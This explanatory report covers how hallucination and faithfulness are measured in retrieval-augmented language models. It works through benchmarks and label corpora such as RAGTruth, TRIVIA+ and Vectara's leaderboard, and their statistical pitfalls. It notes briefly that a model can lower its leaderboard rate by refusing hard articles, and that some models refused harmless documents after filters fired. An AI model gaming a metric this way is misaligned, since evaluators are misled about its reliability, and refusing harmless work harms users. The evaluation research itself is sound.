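# Measuring factual accuracy and hallucination in retrieval-augmented language models

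## What is measured when a model answers from documents

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) has a language model answer questions from a chosen set of documents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text, and on its own it answers from what it learned in training. In a RAG system, another program, the retriever, first searches the documents for passages relevant to the question. The model then writes its answer with those passages as part of its input. Companies use RAG for assistants that answer from staff handbooks, contracts and product manuals, since this material is normally missing from a general model's training data and much of it changes from year to year.

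RAG reduces errors but does not eliminate them. A model can write something that its documents do not support, and *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2026) points out that this happens even when the relevant evidence is in the model's input. A model can also copy accurately from a document that is wrong. Researchers call unsupported statements hallucinations, and some also use the word for false statements. They have counted both in many ways, so a "hallucination rate" alone means little unless readers know what the researchers counted, which text they checked it against, and what total they divided by.

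### From question to answer

The operator of a RAG system first builds an index. Software splits each document into passages and stores, for every passage, either its words or an embedding, which is a list of numbers computed so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When somebody asks a question, the retriever converts it into the same form, compares it with the index and picks the few passages that match best. The system then pastes those passages, called the context, into the model's input next to the question, usually with an instruction to answer from them alone. The model generates its answer from the context and the question, a word or part of a word at a time.

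Errors can occur at every step. The document may be missing because nobody wrote the rule down or nobody added it to the index. The retriever may miss an indexed document, perhaps because the handbook has "entitlement brought forward" where the employee typed "holiday carry-over". It may instead return a document on the right subject that applies to another country or an earlier year. Even with the right passage in the context, the model may misread it and give the limit for part-time staff as the limit for everyone. It may also invent a detail that no passage contains.

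When the document with the answer is missing or the retriever fails to find it, the best reply is an abstention, a statement that the documents do not contain the answer. A wrong document is harder to handle, because often nothing in the context shows that it is wrong.

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant how much annual leave carries over into the next year. The current policy allows 5 days, to be used by 31 March. An older version, still in the index, allowed 10 days, to be used by 30 June. The retriever returns only the older version, and the assistant replies, "10 days, by 30 June, with HR approval." Neither version mentions HR approval.

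That reply contains three claims, meaning statements that can each be checked. "10 days" and "by 30 June" match the text that the retriever supplied, but both are false. "With HR approval" does not appear in any document. An employee who relies on this answer to plan a holiday in May will find that the leave expired at the end of March.

### Faithful and correct

An answer is faithful, or grounded, if the context supports every factual claim in it. It is factually correct if its claims are true, which in a workplace means true according to the document now in force. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, a suite of tests from Google, separate factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to general world knowledge in much the same way. An answer can have either property without the other:

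| | Correct under the policy in force | Not correct under the policy in force |
|---|---|---|
| **Faithful to the context** | "5 days", when the context is the current policy | "10 days", when the context is the superseded policy |
| **Not faithful to the context** | "5 days", when the context is the superseded policy | "With HR approval", whichever version is the context |

An answer can fall in the lower left cell through a lucky slip or, with public facts, because the model's training happened to supply the right answer. Yu and colleagues deliberately count such an answer as unfaithful. They argue that if a customer asks whether a subscription includes priority email support, the evidence should come from the retrieved product documentation and not from anything the model may have memorised, because plans differ and change. Under this rule, an auditor can judge every claim from the retrieved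 text alone.

That trade-off is sensible, but the leave question shows its drawback. If a checker that follows this rule is given the superseded policy, it will pass the outdated answer, "10 days", and flag the correct one, "5 days". The checker is working as designed, but it misjudges the one claim the employee cares about.

An unfaithful claim either contradicts the context or adds something the context does not mention. In an example from Yu and colleagues, the context has four sentences about a free trial: only the free-trial plan qualifies for a promotional extension; only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity; the trial lasts 14 days; and eligible users may request one seven-day extension. The assistant's answer contains five claims. The context contradicts two of them, that the policy applies to all users and that nobody needs to verify anything. It supports the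 claim that the trial lasts 14 days and the claim that verified new users can get one seven-day extension, though a checker has to combine three of the sentences to confirm the latter. The context does not mention the last claim, that the trial includes priority email support.

Many researchers call claims that the documents contradict intrinsic hallucinations, and claims that the documents don't mention extrinsic hallucinations. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) use the terms this way in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, but warn that some researchers group both under "faithfulness hallucination" and reserve "factuality hallucination" for false or fabricated content. Two papers can therefore use the same word but count different things.

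Chen and colleagues add that in question answering, unfaithful content also includes factual errors, "assuming accurate context". That assumption is mostly safe for a research dataset made from reference passages, but it may well be the first to fail in a company archive that holds several versions of the same policy. The retrieved text supports two of the three claims in the leave answer and doesn't mention the third. The policy in force contradicts two of the claims and doesn't mention the other.

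### Scoring the checker

Reading answers against documents is slow work for people, so many studies hand it to a detector, a program that labels an answer or a claim as supported or unsupported by a given text. Some use an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to do the same job. Both make mistakes of their own, and researchers measure those mistakes by comparing the labels with labels from people. Suppose that people have read 1,000 answers and found a hallucination in 200 of them, and that a detector then goes through the same answers:

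| | Contains a hallucination | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Detector flags it** | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| **Detector passes it** | 40 | 720 | 760 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged answers that were bad, here 160 out of 240, or 67%. Recall is the share of bad answers that the detector caught, 160 out of 200, or 80%. The F1 score combines them as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which gives 0.73, and it falls sharply if either is poor. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of bad answers caught (80%) and the share of good answers passed (720 out of 800, or 90%), which is 85%.

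Ordinary accuracy, the share of all labels that are right, would be 88%. But a detector that never flagged anything would still score 80% on this set, because 80% of the answers are clean. That detector's balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as random guessing.

Precision depends on how common hallucinations are. If the detector in the table is used on a better assistant, with only 50 bad answers in 1,000, and its detection and false-alarm rates stay the same, it catches 40 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the 950 clean ones. Balanced accuracy is still 85%, but precision drops to 30%, so staff who review the flags will find that seven in ten are false alarms. F1 also falls, to 0.43. A precision or F1 figure from a test set with many errors will therefore overstate how well a detector performs where errors are rare.

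On a set of 408 answers, Yu and colleagues' own detector had a precision of 0.845 and a recall of 0.718, for an F1 of 0.776. Most of the answers it flagged did contain a hallucination, but it missed 28% of the answers that had one. In the FACTS suite, an LLM judge that checks answers about images for contradictions caught 78.3% of the cases where people had found one and passed 82.3% of the clean cases, for a balanced accuracy of 80.3%, but only 63.4% of its flags were correct.

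### Out of how many

Even with perfect labels, the hallucination rate depends on whether we count answers or claims. Yu and colleagues flag a whole answer if any claim in it fails, which is reasonable because one wrong deadline can be enough to cause harm. The free-trial answer has a hallucination rate of 100% by that rule, but 60% if we count claims, because three of its five claims fail.

The hallucination rate per answer rises with the length of the answer. If each claim independently has a 2% chance of being hallucinated, about 10% of answers with five claims will contain at least one hallucination, compared with about 45% of answers with thirty, even though the rate per claim is the same. So a rate per answer from a test of short replies cannot be compared directly with one from a test of long reports, and an assistant can improve its rate per answer just by writing less.

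A less familiar denominator is the number of questions that the model failed to answer correctly. It appears in AA-Omniscience, a widely quoted test from Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models. AA-Omniscience is a closed-book test: the model gets a question and has to answer from memory, with no documents and no search tool. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the procedure. The questions come from authoritative sources in fields such as law, health and software engineering, and each has one short, exact answer. The prompt tells the model to answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong. A grading model then sorts the replies into four groups. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partly correct because it lacks the decimal place, "28.0" is incorrect, and a reply that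 the model is not certain counts as not attempted. The hallucination rate is

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted).

The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, counting only the questions it does not answer correctly. Artificial Analysis also publishes accuracy, the share of all questions that the model answers correctly, and a net score, the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect.

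As of early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current edition. Two Google models, Gemini 4 Carbon at its medium reasoning setting and Gemini 4 Argon at high, have the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) has fuller figures for both at the high setting. In the table, the share of wrong answers is accuracy minus net score. Fable's hallucination rate is calculated from the rounded figures, so it could be several points off.

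| Model and setting | Correct, % of all questions | Wrong, % of all questions | Hallucination rate, % of questions not answered correctly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79 | about 12 | about 57 | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58 | about 4 | 11 | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48 | about 2 | 4 | 46 |

Fable gives a wrong answer to about one question in eight. Its hallucination rate is above 50% because the rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, and on those few it usually guesses. Argon fails to answer about half the questions correctly but almost never guesses. Which model is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score counts a wrong answer as doing as much harm as a right one does good, and Fable scores much higher by that measure. Argon comes out ahead if a wrong answer does more than about three times as much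 harm as a right one does good.

A low hallucination rate is also easy to achieve. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of zero and a net score of zero, and Jackson and colleagues observe that it would have ranked fourth among the 36 models in their original test. The third-lowest rate on the current list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model.

The rate also doesn't carry over from one set of questions to another. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for that model in September, on the older questions. By late October, the rate was 4% on version 1.1. In between, Artificial Analysis (2026) had removed public questions and ones that had become too easy, added new questions, and revised faulty ones.

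### Why a test of memory is not a test of reading

None of these figures shows how well a model works from documents. According to *Intelligence Benchmarking*, Artificial Analysis' account of its methods, the current edition of AA-Omniscience has 3,000 questions and allows no tools. The model has no retriever and no context, so it cannot miss a document, confuse it with another or misread it. Of the five errors that can spoil an answer in a RAG system, only invention can occur, and it occurs under different conditions. A model asked the leave question without documents should reply that it does not know. But the assistant in the example had a document that answered the question, and a model that abstains whenever its memory fails could still have repeated "10 days".

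Jackson and colleagues argue that memory is relevant because a model has to recognise a question's acronyms and setting to search for the right thing, and because a model that can tell when it does not know something can better decide when to search. Both points are plausible, but even if closed-book knowledge helps a model work with documents, testing that knowledge cannot replace testing the document work itself.

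Models tested both from memory and from a supplied document can rank differently on the two tests. In the FACTS suite of 2025, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus scored 30.6% on questions from memory and 62.1% on long answers that had to stay within a supplied document, while OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% from memory and 36.2% from the document. Anyone who used the memory test to choose between them for a document assistant would have picked the model that scored lower on the document test. These models are old, but nothing in newer results suggests that one score can now substitute for the other. Gemini 4 Carbon has a low closed-book hallucination rate, but it met every grading criterion on only 28.4% of the tasks in GDP.pdf, a separate test in which the model answers from a long professional document. Its successor, Gemini 4 Neon, did so on 33.4%, which Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate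 its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) puts level with the highest scores so far. An answer can also fail a GDP.pdf task by leaving something out, so the other 71.6% of Carbon's answers were not necessarily all hallucinations.

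## RAGTruth and TRIVIA+: collections of errors labelled by people

Precision, recall and balanced accuracy compare a detector's labels with labels from people. To produce the human labels, researchers collect questions and source passages, have several language models answer the questions, and pay people to mark whatever in each answer its passages do not support. Part of the resulting corpus becomes a test set, on which anyone can measure how often a detector agrees with the annotators. The rest can be used to train new detectors.

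A corpus also gives a hallucination rate for the models that wrote the answers, but that rate becomes outdated as quickly as the models do. The corpus remains useful for testing detectors for longer, provided that its labels are correct and its errors resemble those of current models.

### RAGTruth

RAGTruth has been the usual test set since 2024. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built it from 2,965 inputs: 989 everyday questions with three web passages each, 1,033 sets of data about restaurants and bars to turn into descriptions, and 943 news articles to summarise. Six models (OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and Mistral-7B) responded to every input, giving 17,790 answers.

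Two annotators read each answer independently and marked the exact span of words at fault. They labelled each span as a conflict with the source or a baseless addition to it, and as evident or subtle. In one example, according to the source, 3D ultrasound scans are best done between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model's answer gave 20 to 32 weeks as the time for the best pictures, which is an evident conflict even though both numbers appear in the source. Additions that might well be true also counted as hallucinations, but they have a separate tag so that users of the corpus can exclude them.

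The two annotators agreed on whether an answer contained any hallucination 91.8% of the time, and on the spans 78.8% of the time. A third person reviewed the cases where they differed considerably. Some disagreement about spans is unavoidable, because one reader marks a wrong number and another marks the whole clause around it. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, measured this on a different corpus by comparing each person's spans with those marked by the majority of the other annotators. The average F1 was 0.65 when overlapping characters counted, and 0.29 when the boundaries had to match exactly. A detector that scores 0.5 at finding spans may therefore be closer to human performance than it looks.

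RAGTruth's annotators found a hallucination in 43.1% of all answers, and in 68.6% of the restaurant descriptions. The rate was 14% for GPT-4 and 66% for Mistral-7B. These figures are for models from 2023 and don't measure how often current models hallucinate.

The detector results had a longer influence. When Niu and colleagues prompted GPT-4-turbo to look for hallucinations, it caught 97.9% of the answers that contained them, but the annotators agreed with only 46.9% of its flags, for an F1 of 0.634. Llama-2-13B, a much smaller model, reached 0.787 after fine-tuning (further training) on the part of RAGTruth outside the test set. Later work on the labels casts doubt on the natural conclusion from these results, that good training data matters more than a strong model.

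### What the annotators missed

RAGTruth++ rechecked 408 of the test answers and raised the number of marked spans from 86 to 865. Yu and colleagues then reviewed 2,675 answers, almost the whole test set. They had a language model judge every answer and selected the 1,546 where its verdict differed from the original labels. Two of the researchers reviewed each of these and resolved their disagreements by discussion. They found at least one hallucination in each of 676 answers that the original annotators had labelled as having none.

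Some of the missed errors are clear. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the answer gives "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another source names a plaintiff as Joe Doe, and the answer calls him John Doe. But the largest group, 39% of the new spans, are unsupported generalisations, such as calling a country a common route to a destination when the source only calls it the easiest place to enter from. A more lenient reader might accept that. The new labels are stricter and more complete than the old ones, but they are not neutral. The reviewers had also built a detector, which they went on to test with the new labels. They kept the old labels wherever the language model agreed with them, and spot-checked only 70 of those answers, of which more than 98% were labelled correctly.

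The new labels have a large effect on detector scores. The original annotators marked errors in 943 of 2,700 test answers, or 35%. Yu and colleagues report 1.68 times as many, which would be about 59%. A detector that agreed with all the new labels would get an F1 of about 0.72 when scored against the old ones, lower than the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B got in 2024. That model must have learned, in part, which errors RAGTruth's annotators tended to mark. Some of GPT-4-turbo's false alarms were probably real errors.

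Newer detectors' scores have to be read with this in mind. *Beyond Document Grounding* (Kovács, He and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, a small model released this year, and reached 0.818 on the original labels. Its three-point lead over 0.787 comes from a single training run, so it is weak evidence of progress. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) trained Llama-2 detectors of two sizes five times each, changing only the random starting point. At each size, one of the five runs failed outright. Among the other runs, the larger model averaged 0.788 and the smaller 0.748, and even that gap was too uncertain to count as a difference.

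Yu and colleagues tested their detector on the new labels with a stronger judge, the open-weight model GLM-4.7. It caught 99.2% of the bad answers, and 66.3% of its flags were right, giving an F1 of 0.795. If 59% of the answers are bad, it flagged nearly nine in ten answers, including about seven in ten of the clean ones. Flagging every answer would have given an F1 of 0.74. The same judge did better on the 408 answers of RAGTruth++, with an F1 of 0.887. None of these studies tested the strongest commercial models of 2026 as judges, so it is unclear how well the best available detector would do on the corrected labels.

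The corpus has other faults. *100% Elimination of Hallucinations on RAGTruth for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo*, a 2024 paper, promotes a system called Acurai, and finding faults helps its case, but its examples are easy to check. In one, a passage on reheating chicken jumps from step 1 to "tep 4". Researchers still use RAGTruth mainly because there is no replacement. *CORTEX* (2026) calls it the only public RAG collection with human labels detailed enough to test detectors word by word. In *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards*, Jia, Chang and colleagues (2026) were still using it in October to compare hallucination rates.

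### TRIVIA+

TRIVIA+, from a team at Amazon, puts more people on each answer. Chen and colleagues began by listing seven properties that a hallucination corpus should have:

1. errors that models made in the ordinary course of answering;
2. test labels that people have verified;
3. long contexts;
4. a separate set of training labels with realistic mistakes in them;
5. both contradictions and unsupported additions;
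6. answers from several models;
7. texts from several domains.

They checked 23 existing collections and found none with all seven. The list is sensible, but they were building a corpus to match it. According to their table, RAGTruth lacks only the fourth.

TRIVIA+ has 3,224 answers to questions from five public datasets, which draw on sources including web searches, Wikipedia articles and papers on COVID-19. The answers come from Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B and a large commercial model from 2024 that the researchers could not name for legal reasons. The contexts have a median length of 2,800 characters and a maximum of 94,000. The longest context in the question-answering part of RAGTruth is 2,800 characters.

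Annotators labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary. Supplementary sentences make no factual claim about the question. In the first round, which covered about a third of the data, two people labelled each answer. If they disagreed, two more people labelled it, and if there was still no clear majority, another two did. The researchers then dropped the annotators a statistical model had identified as unreliable, and had three people label each of the remaining answers. An answer counts as unfaithful if even one sentence is contradicted or not mentioned. For example, one answer about the Battle of Gettysburg gives the correct dates and place but is unfaithful because it adds that there were over 50,000 casualties, a number missing from the source.

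Even after two rounds of training, an individual annotator was right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent, that figure would have been at least 92%, so annotators must tend to make mistakes on the same sentences. This makes extra votes less useful, because they correct careless slips but not errors that everyone makes. The first round of labelling stopped at two annotators when they agreed, so any errors they shared went uncorrected in that round. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46. Part of the gap between today's detectors and a perfect score on TRIVIA+ is therefore probably due to errors in the labels.

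### Errors written to order

Labelling natural answers is expensive partly because most of what people read is fine. A cheaper way is to have a model write false answers on purpose, which gives the labels for free. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *HaluEval*, produced 30,000 errors like this. They gave ChatGPT a question, the right answer and a source text, and told it to write something plausible but wrong. One of the examples in the instructions asks which U.S. highway gives access to Zilpo Road; the right answer is Highway 60 and the false one Highway 70. ChatGPT wrote two false answers each time and then picked the more convincing. (A smaller part of HaluEval has 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT replies that people labelled, with a kappa of 0.81.)

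Chen and colleagues tested the same detectors on prompted and natural errors. The fine-tuned detector in the table is Mistral-7B, trained separately for each corpus. The judge is Claude Sonnet 3.5, first with instructions alone and then with three worked examples added (few-shot prompting). SelfCheckGPT samples further answers to the same question and flags the original if they are inconsistent with it.

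| Detector (F1) | HaluEval, prompted errors | RAGTruth questions, natural errors | TRIVIA+, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned detector | 0.996 | 0.671 | 0.663 |
| LLM judge | 0.825 | 0.617 | 0.694 |
| Few-shot judge | 0.828 | 0.628 | 0.692 |
| SelfCheckGPT with Claude | 0.869 | 0.346 | 0.675 |

The fine-tuned detector is almost perfect on prompted errors and mediocre on natural ones. Even the lower figures are slightly inflated, because the researchers chose its cut-off score on the test set, as they did for SelfCheckGPT. The judge still beat both on TRIVIA+ without being tuned on the test set.

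HaluEval is easy because its false answers are much longer than its correct ones, which has little to do with hallucination. According to *Chainpoll* (2023), the false answers average 66 characters and the correct ones 14, despite an instruction to keep the lengths close. About 90% of the correct answers are under 25 characters, compared with only 5% of the false ones. A rule that flags every answer of 25 characters or more, without using the source, would therefore have an F1 of about 0.93 on a set with equal numbers of each, which is higher than the LLM judge's score.

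Natural errors do not remove this problem entirely, since long answers go wrong more often than short ones. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that length alone often matched more elaborate detectors on answers that models wrote normally. In a financial corpus examined in *Beyond Binary Detection* (2026), hallucinated answers average 76.5 words and the others 35.0. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) recommends comparing every detector with a trivial one and testing it on a different corpus from the one used to train or tune it. These two precautions would expose most such shortcuts. The results in the table come from training and testing within one corpus, and Chen and colleagues leave testing across corpora for later.

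Artificial errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026) describes a detector trained only on errors that a model had inserted into reviews of scientific papers. On 1,161 real reviews, it found all 20 hallucinations that people had identified, but it also flagged 22.1% of the clean reviews, or about 250 false alarms. With only 20 cases, a detector that catches 90% of errors would still find all of them about one time in eight. Kovács and colleagues avoid the length problem by changing only a few words in a correct answer, such as the name of one function in a piece of code. General models used as judges located these changes poorly, with an F1 of at most 0.22 on code, against 0.60 for the fine-tuned detector. But that detector had trained on edits made in the same way, so the comparison favours it, and the result doesn't show how well it would find mistakes that coding assistants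 make unprompted.

### Longer contexts

TRIVIA+ includes long documents, so Chen and colleagues could test how well detectors work on them. The LLM judge's F1 fell from 0.712 on contexts under 1,000 characters to 0.621 on those over 5,000, and the fine-tuned detector's fell from 0.725 to 0.504. They conclude that all detectors degrade sharply on long contexts.

The judge's F1 may be lower in the long group only because bad answers are rarer there, at 27.8% against 40.0% in the short group. Rarer bad answers lower F1 even if the judge's error rates stay the same. Over the whole test set, the judge caught 82% of the bad answers and wrongly flagged about 29% of the clean ones. At those rates, its F1 would be about 0.73 in the short group and 0.64 in the long one. That drop of 0.09 is as large as the one observed, so there is no evidence here that length itself made the judge worse. The same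 calculation accounts for less than half of the fine-tuned detector's drop. That detector did get worse on long examples, perhaps because the researchers had to leave the longest 16% of the examples out of its training.

The evidence is thin in any case. The test set has 645 answers, of which roughly 200 would be in the long group. "Long" starts at 5,000 characters, which is less than two printed pages. The results include no separate score for contexts of 50,000 characters or more, which a workplace assistant that reads whole contracts would routinely handle.

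### Labels from a language model

Many teams cannot afford six annotators per answer, so they have a language model supply the labels. Chen and colleagues tested how this affects the detectors' scores by grading the detectors against labels from a language model, which matched the human labels 74.9% of the time. They also made three altered versions of the human labels, each with about 15% of the labels changed. One used the dissenting labels of particular annotators, one used dissenting votes picked at random, and one flipped labels at random.

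| Test labels | Few-shot judge, F1 | Fine-tuned detector, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Human majority | 0.692 | 0.663 |
| Language model | 0.929 | 0.708 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.682 | 0.664 |
| Dissenting votes | 0.636 | 0.612 |
| Random flips | 0.613 | 0.620 |

The few-shot judge's high score of 0.929 measures how much it agrees with the language model that supplied the labels. Both worked from the same basic instructions, except that the judge also had three examples, so they make many of the same mistakes, and each shared mistake counts as a success. The fine-tuned detector, which resembles the labelling model less, gains far less from being graded against that model's labels.

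Random flips instead make detectors look worse than they are, because many of the flipped labels belong to easy answers that the detectors had judged correctly. Mistakes in the training labels matter less than either. When the fine-tuned detector was trained on damaged labels and tested on the human ones, its F1 fell from 0.663 to between 0.631 and 0.643.

So a high score against machine labels is no evidence that a judge is accurate, and the measured hallucination rate can also depend on the choice of judge. Mulakkayala and colleagues gave three judges the same 916 answers, in which a model had rewritten or removed suspect claims. A Qwen model flagged hallucinations in 65.2% of them, a Llama model in 70.5% and a Gemma model in 97.7%. The changes improved the results under all three judges, so a judge can be good enough to compare two versions of a system and still be useless for measuring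 how often either one hallucinates.

### Old models, chosen questions and public texts

The answers in both corpora come from old models. *ReDeEP* (2024) added answers from Llama-3-8B to RAGTruth, labelled by three annotators, but that model is also long out of date. Current models make fewer errors, and their remaining errors are probably subtler and so harder for detectors to find, though neither corpus can be used to test this.

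The share of TRIVIA+ answers that contain a hallucination, 35%, also reflects how the questions were chosen and is not a natural rate. To avoid paying people to read thousands of good answers, Chen and colleagues first put the questions to the commercial model and kept those where its reply shared almost no words with the reference answer. They then had the other two models answer the same questions. The filter's effect is visible even within the corpus, where 37% of the answers with the least overlap were bad, compared with 20% of those with slightly more. The rate also depends on the mix of questions. Half the answers were bad in the part that requires counting or arithmetic over a paragraph, compared with 14% in the part on COVID-19. Even the commercial model's own rate of 18.4% comes from questions chosen because it had seemed to fail on them.

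The texts are also public, so the models' training data probably included many of the facts. A model trained on text that gives the number of deaths at Gettysburg may add that number even when the passage omits it. Its training data would not include a company's leave policy, so its unsupported additions there would more often be false. The passages in TRIVIA+ also came from the source datasets, so it has no cases in which a retriever returned an outdated policy. Its labels would not reveal such a case anyway, because annotators had to mark a statement as supported if the article backed it, even when the statement was clearly wrong by common knowledge.

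## Vectara's leaderboard: ranking models with an automatic detector

Human labeling is too slow to provide a hallucination rate for a model released last week. Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, has published hallucination rates on a public leaderboard since November 2023, using an automatic detector instead of human readers. By 2025 the leaderboard covered more than 130 models.

On the first edition of its *Hallucination Leaderboard* project page, Vectara defended using an automatic detector instead of human reviewers. It argued that people would have to start again with every new model, and that nobody else could repeat their work exactly. It also argued that building a program that finds hallucinations is much easier than building a model that never produces them, and that the program can stand in for people as long as its verdicts correlate highly with theirs. Vectara's own researchers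 have since tested whether the verdicts do correlate, and the detector did poorly.

### How the ranking works

Vectara sends every model the same articles, one at a time, with an instruction to summarise each using only its text. The Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) then compares each summary with its article and gives it a score from 0 to 1. A model's hallucination rate is the share of its summaries that score below 0.5, which Vectara counts as hallucinations.

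HHEM is a small model trained for this one task. Its open version has 110 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while large language models have many billions. Vectara keeps most of the training details confidential, but *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) discloses that the training data included part of RAGTruth, whose annotators missed many errors.

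The first version of the leaderboard used 1,000 short documents, mainly news stories, with a median length of 217 words. A quarter had 42 words or fewer. Some models refused to summarise some documents, often because a content filter reacted to a harmless word, so Vectara scored all models on the 831 documents that every model had summarised.

The best models' hallucination rates soon fell close to zero. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the first-placed model had a rate of 0.6% and the fifth-placed one 0.9%, a difference of two or three summaries. GPT-3.5-Turbo, from 2023, had a rate of 1.9%, much lower than the 4.2% of the newly released Claude Opus 4.1.

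### Longer articles and a new order

In late 2025 Vectara replaced the articles. The current set has more than 7,700, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Vectara considers about half of them complex, such as a chip manual's account of which pins control the boot order. The new instruction also forbids inference and outside knowledge, and limits a summary to a fifth of the article's length. According to DEV.co's *hallucination-leaderboard*, a software agency's profile of the project, the articles run from 50 to 24,000 words, the detector is now HHEM-2.3, and Vectara was still updating the rankings in May 2026.

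The order of the models changed a great deal:

| Model | Old articles, August 2025 | New articles, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 2.9% (44th) | 3.3% (1st) |
| GPT-5 | 1.4% (13th, high reasoning setting) | above 10% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2.4% (32nd) | above 10% |
| Grok 4 | 4.8% | above 10% |

Gemini 3 Pro, Google's strongest model at the time, had a rate of 13.6% and missed the top 25. All of these models now have successors, so the figures are no use for choosing a model today, but they do show that the old ranking was a poor guide to performance on longer and harder texts. Vectara changed the articles and the instruction together, so the published rates can't be used to separate the effects of the two changes. Vectara reports that rates rise with an article's length and complexity.

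Vectara also now calculates the hallucination rate using only the articles a model actually summarised, and publishes the share it answered alongside. A model can therefore lower its rate by refusing difficult articles. For example, if a model would hallucinate on 10% of all articles but refuses the hardest 5%, half of which it would have got wrong, its rate falls to 7.9%. Vectara's list of the top 25 at launch included only models that answered at least 95% of the articles, which limits this reduction but still allows one as large as in the example.

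### The same summaries under two detectors

Vectara's old leaderboard began with HHEM-1.0 as its detector and later switched to HHEM-2.1. For six models, the share of documents answered and the average summary length are identical to one decimal place in the 2023 and 2025 lists. The summaries are therefore almost certainly the same and only the detector has changed, so the two lists happen to show how changing the detector affects these models' scores.

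| Model | HHEM-1.0, November 2023 | HHEM-2.1, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0% | 1.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1% | 5.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6% | 11.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| Claude 2 | 8.5% | 17.4% |

The rates of the two OpenAI models nearly halved, while those of Claude 2 and the smaller Llama models roughly doubled. The ranking hardly changed, but Claude 2 appeared to hallucinate about three times as often as GPT-4 in 2023 and nearly ten times as often under the new detector. Without human labels for these summaries, we can't say which ratio is more accurate.

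### FaithBench: the articles detectors disagree on

To find out how well detectors do on summaries by more recent models, researchers from Vectara and several universities built FaithBench. They ran several detectors on summaries from the leaderboard and picked 75 articles on which the detectors disagreed most. For each article they took ten summaries, each by a different model, among them GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1. Annotators then marked the faulty spans and gave each one of three labels:

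- *unwanted*, if the article contradicts the words or does not support them;
- *benign*, if the article does not contain the information but general knowledge supports it;
- *questionable*, if the case is unclear.

Tamber and colleagues gave each summary the most severe label that a majority of its annotators had chosen. This produced 396 unwanted, 84 benign and 67 questionable summaries, and 203 with no fault. The share of bad summaries is high because of the choice of articles, so it isn't an estimate of how often these models hallucinate.

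Tamber and colleagues tested detectors on unwanted and faultless summaries, leaving out the ambiguous ones. The best existing method used o3-mini-high, an OpenAI reasoning model, with instructions from Google's FACTS Grounding test, and reached a balanced accuracy of 68.8%. The open version of HHEM reached 52.6% when it was given each summary whole, and 66.7% when another model first split the summary into claims.

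HHEM scored low partly because of how the test articles were chosen. They were texts on which several detectors, including HHEM, gave conflicting results, and a detector can be expected to do badly on such texts. But HHEM's balanced accuracy was also only 64.4% on RAGTruth's summaries, which were not chosen this way. Large general models did much better on those summaries, with GPT-4o reaching 85.1%.

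### FaithJudge: a judge with an answer key

FaithJudge is an LLM judge that assesses a summary using other summaries of the same article, together with the spans that annotators marked in them, the relevant parts of the source and the labels. For the test on FaithBench, Tamber and colleagues gave it nine labelled summaries of an article and asked it to judge the tenth.

With o3-mini-high as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% to 84.0%. As the number of examples grew, the judge caught more of the bad summaries and wrongly flagged only slightly more of the clean ones. On RAGTruth, the gains over the same judge without examples were smaller, at about four points for answers to questions, five for summaries and ten for descriptions of businesses.

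The examples probably help in two ways. Different models tend to make mistakes about the same sentence in an article, so an error marked in one summary helps the judge find errors in others. The labels also show the judge how strict these annotators were, which raises its agreement with them even where their labels are debatable. Tamber and colleagues say they noticed some wrong labels in FaithBench.

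FaithJudge needs human labels for the specific text that a summary draws on. A company could meet that condition for a fixed test set by having staff label several answers to each of 100 questions. The judge could then use those labels for every new model the company tried, until the underlying documents changed. The questions that employees ask day to day have no such labels, so the judge would perform only as well on them as it does without examples. Even on labelled articles, a newer model may make mistakes unlike any in the examples. The 84.0% does not measure how well the judge handles such mistakes, because it comes from summaries by the same ten models that supplied the examples.

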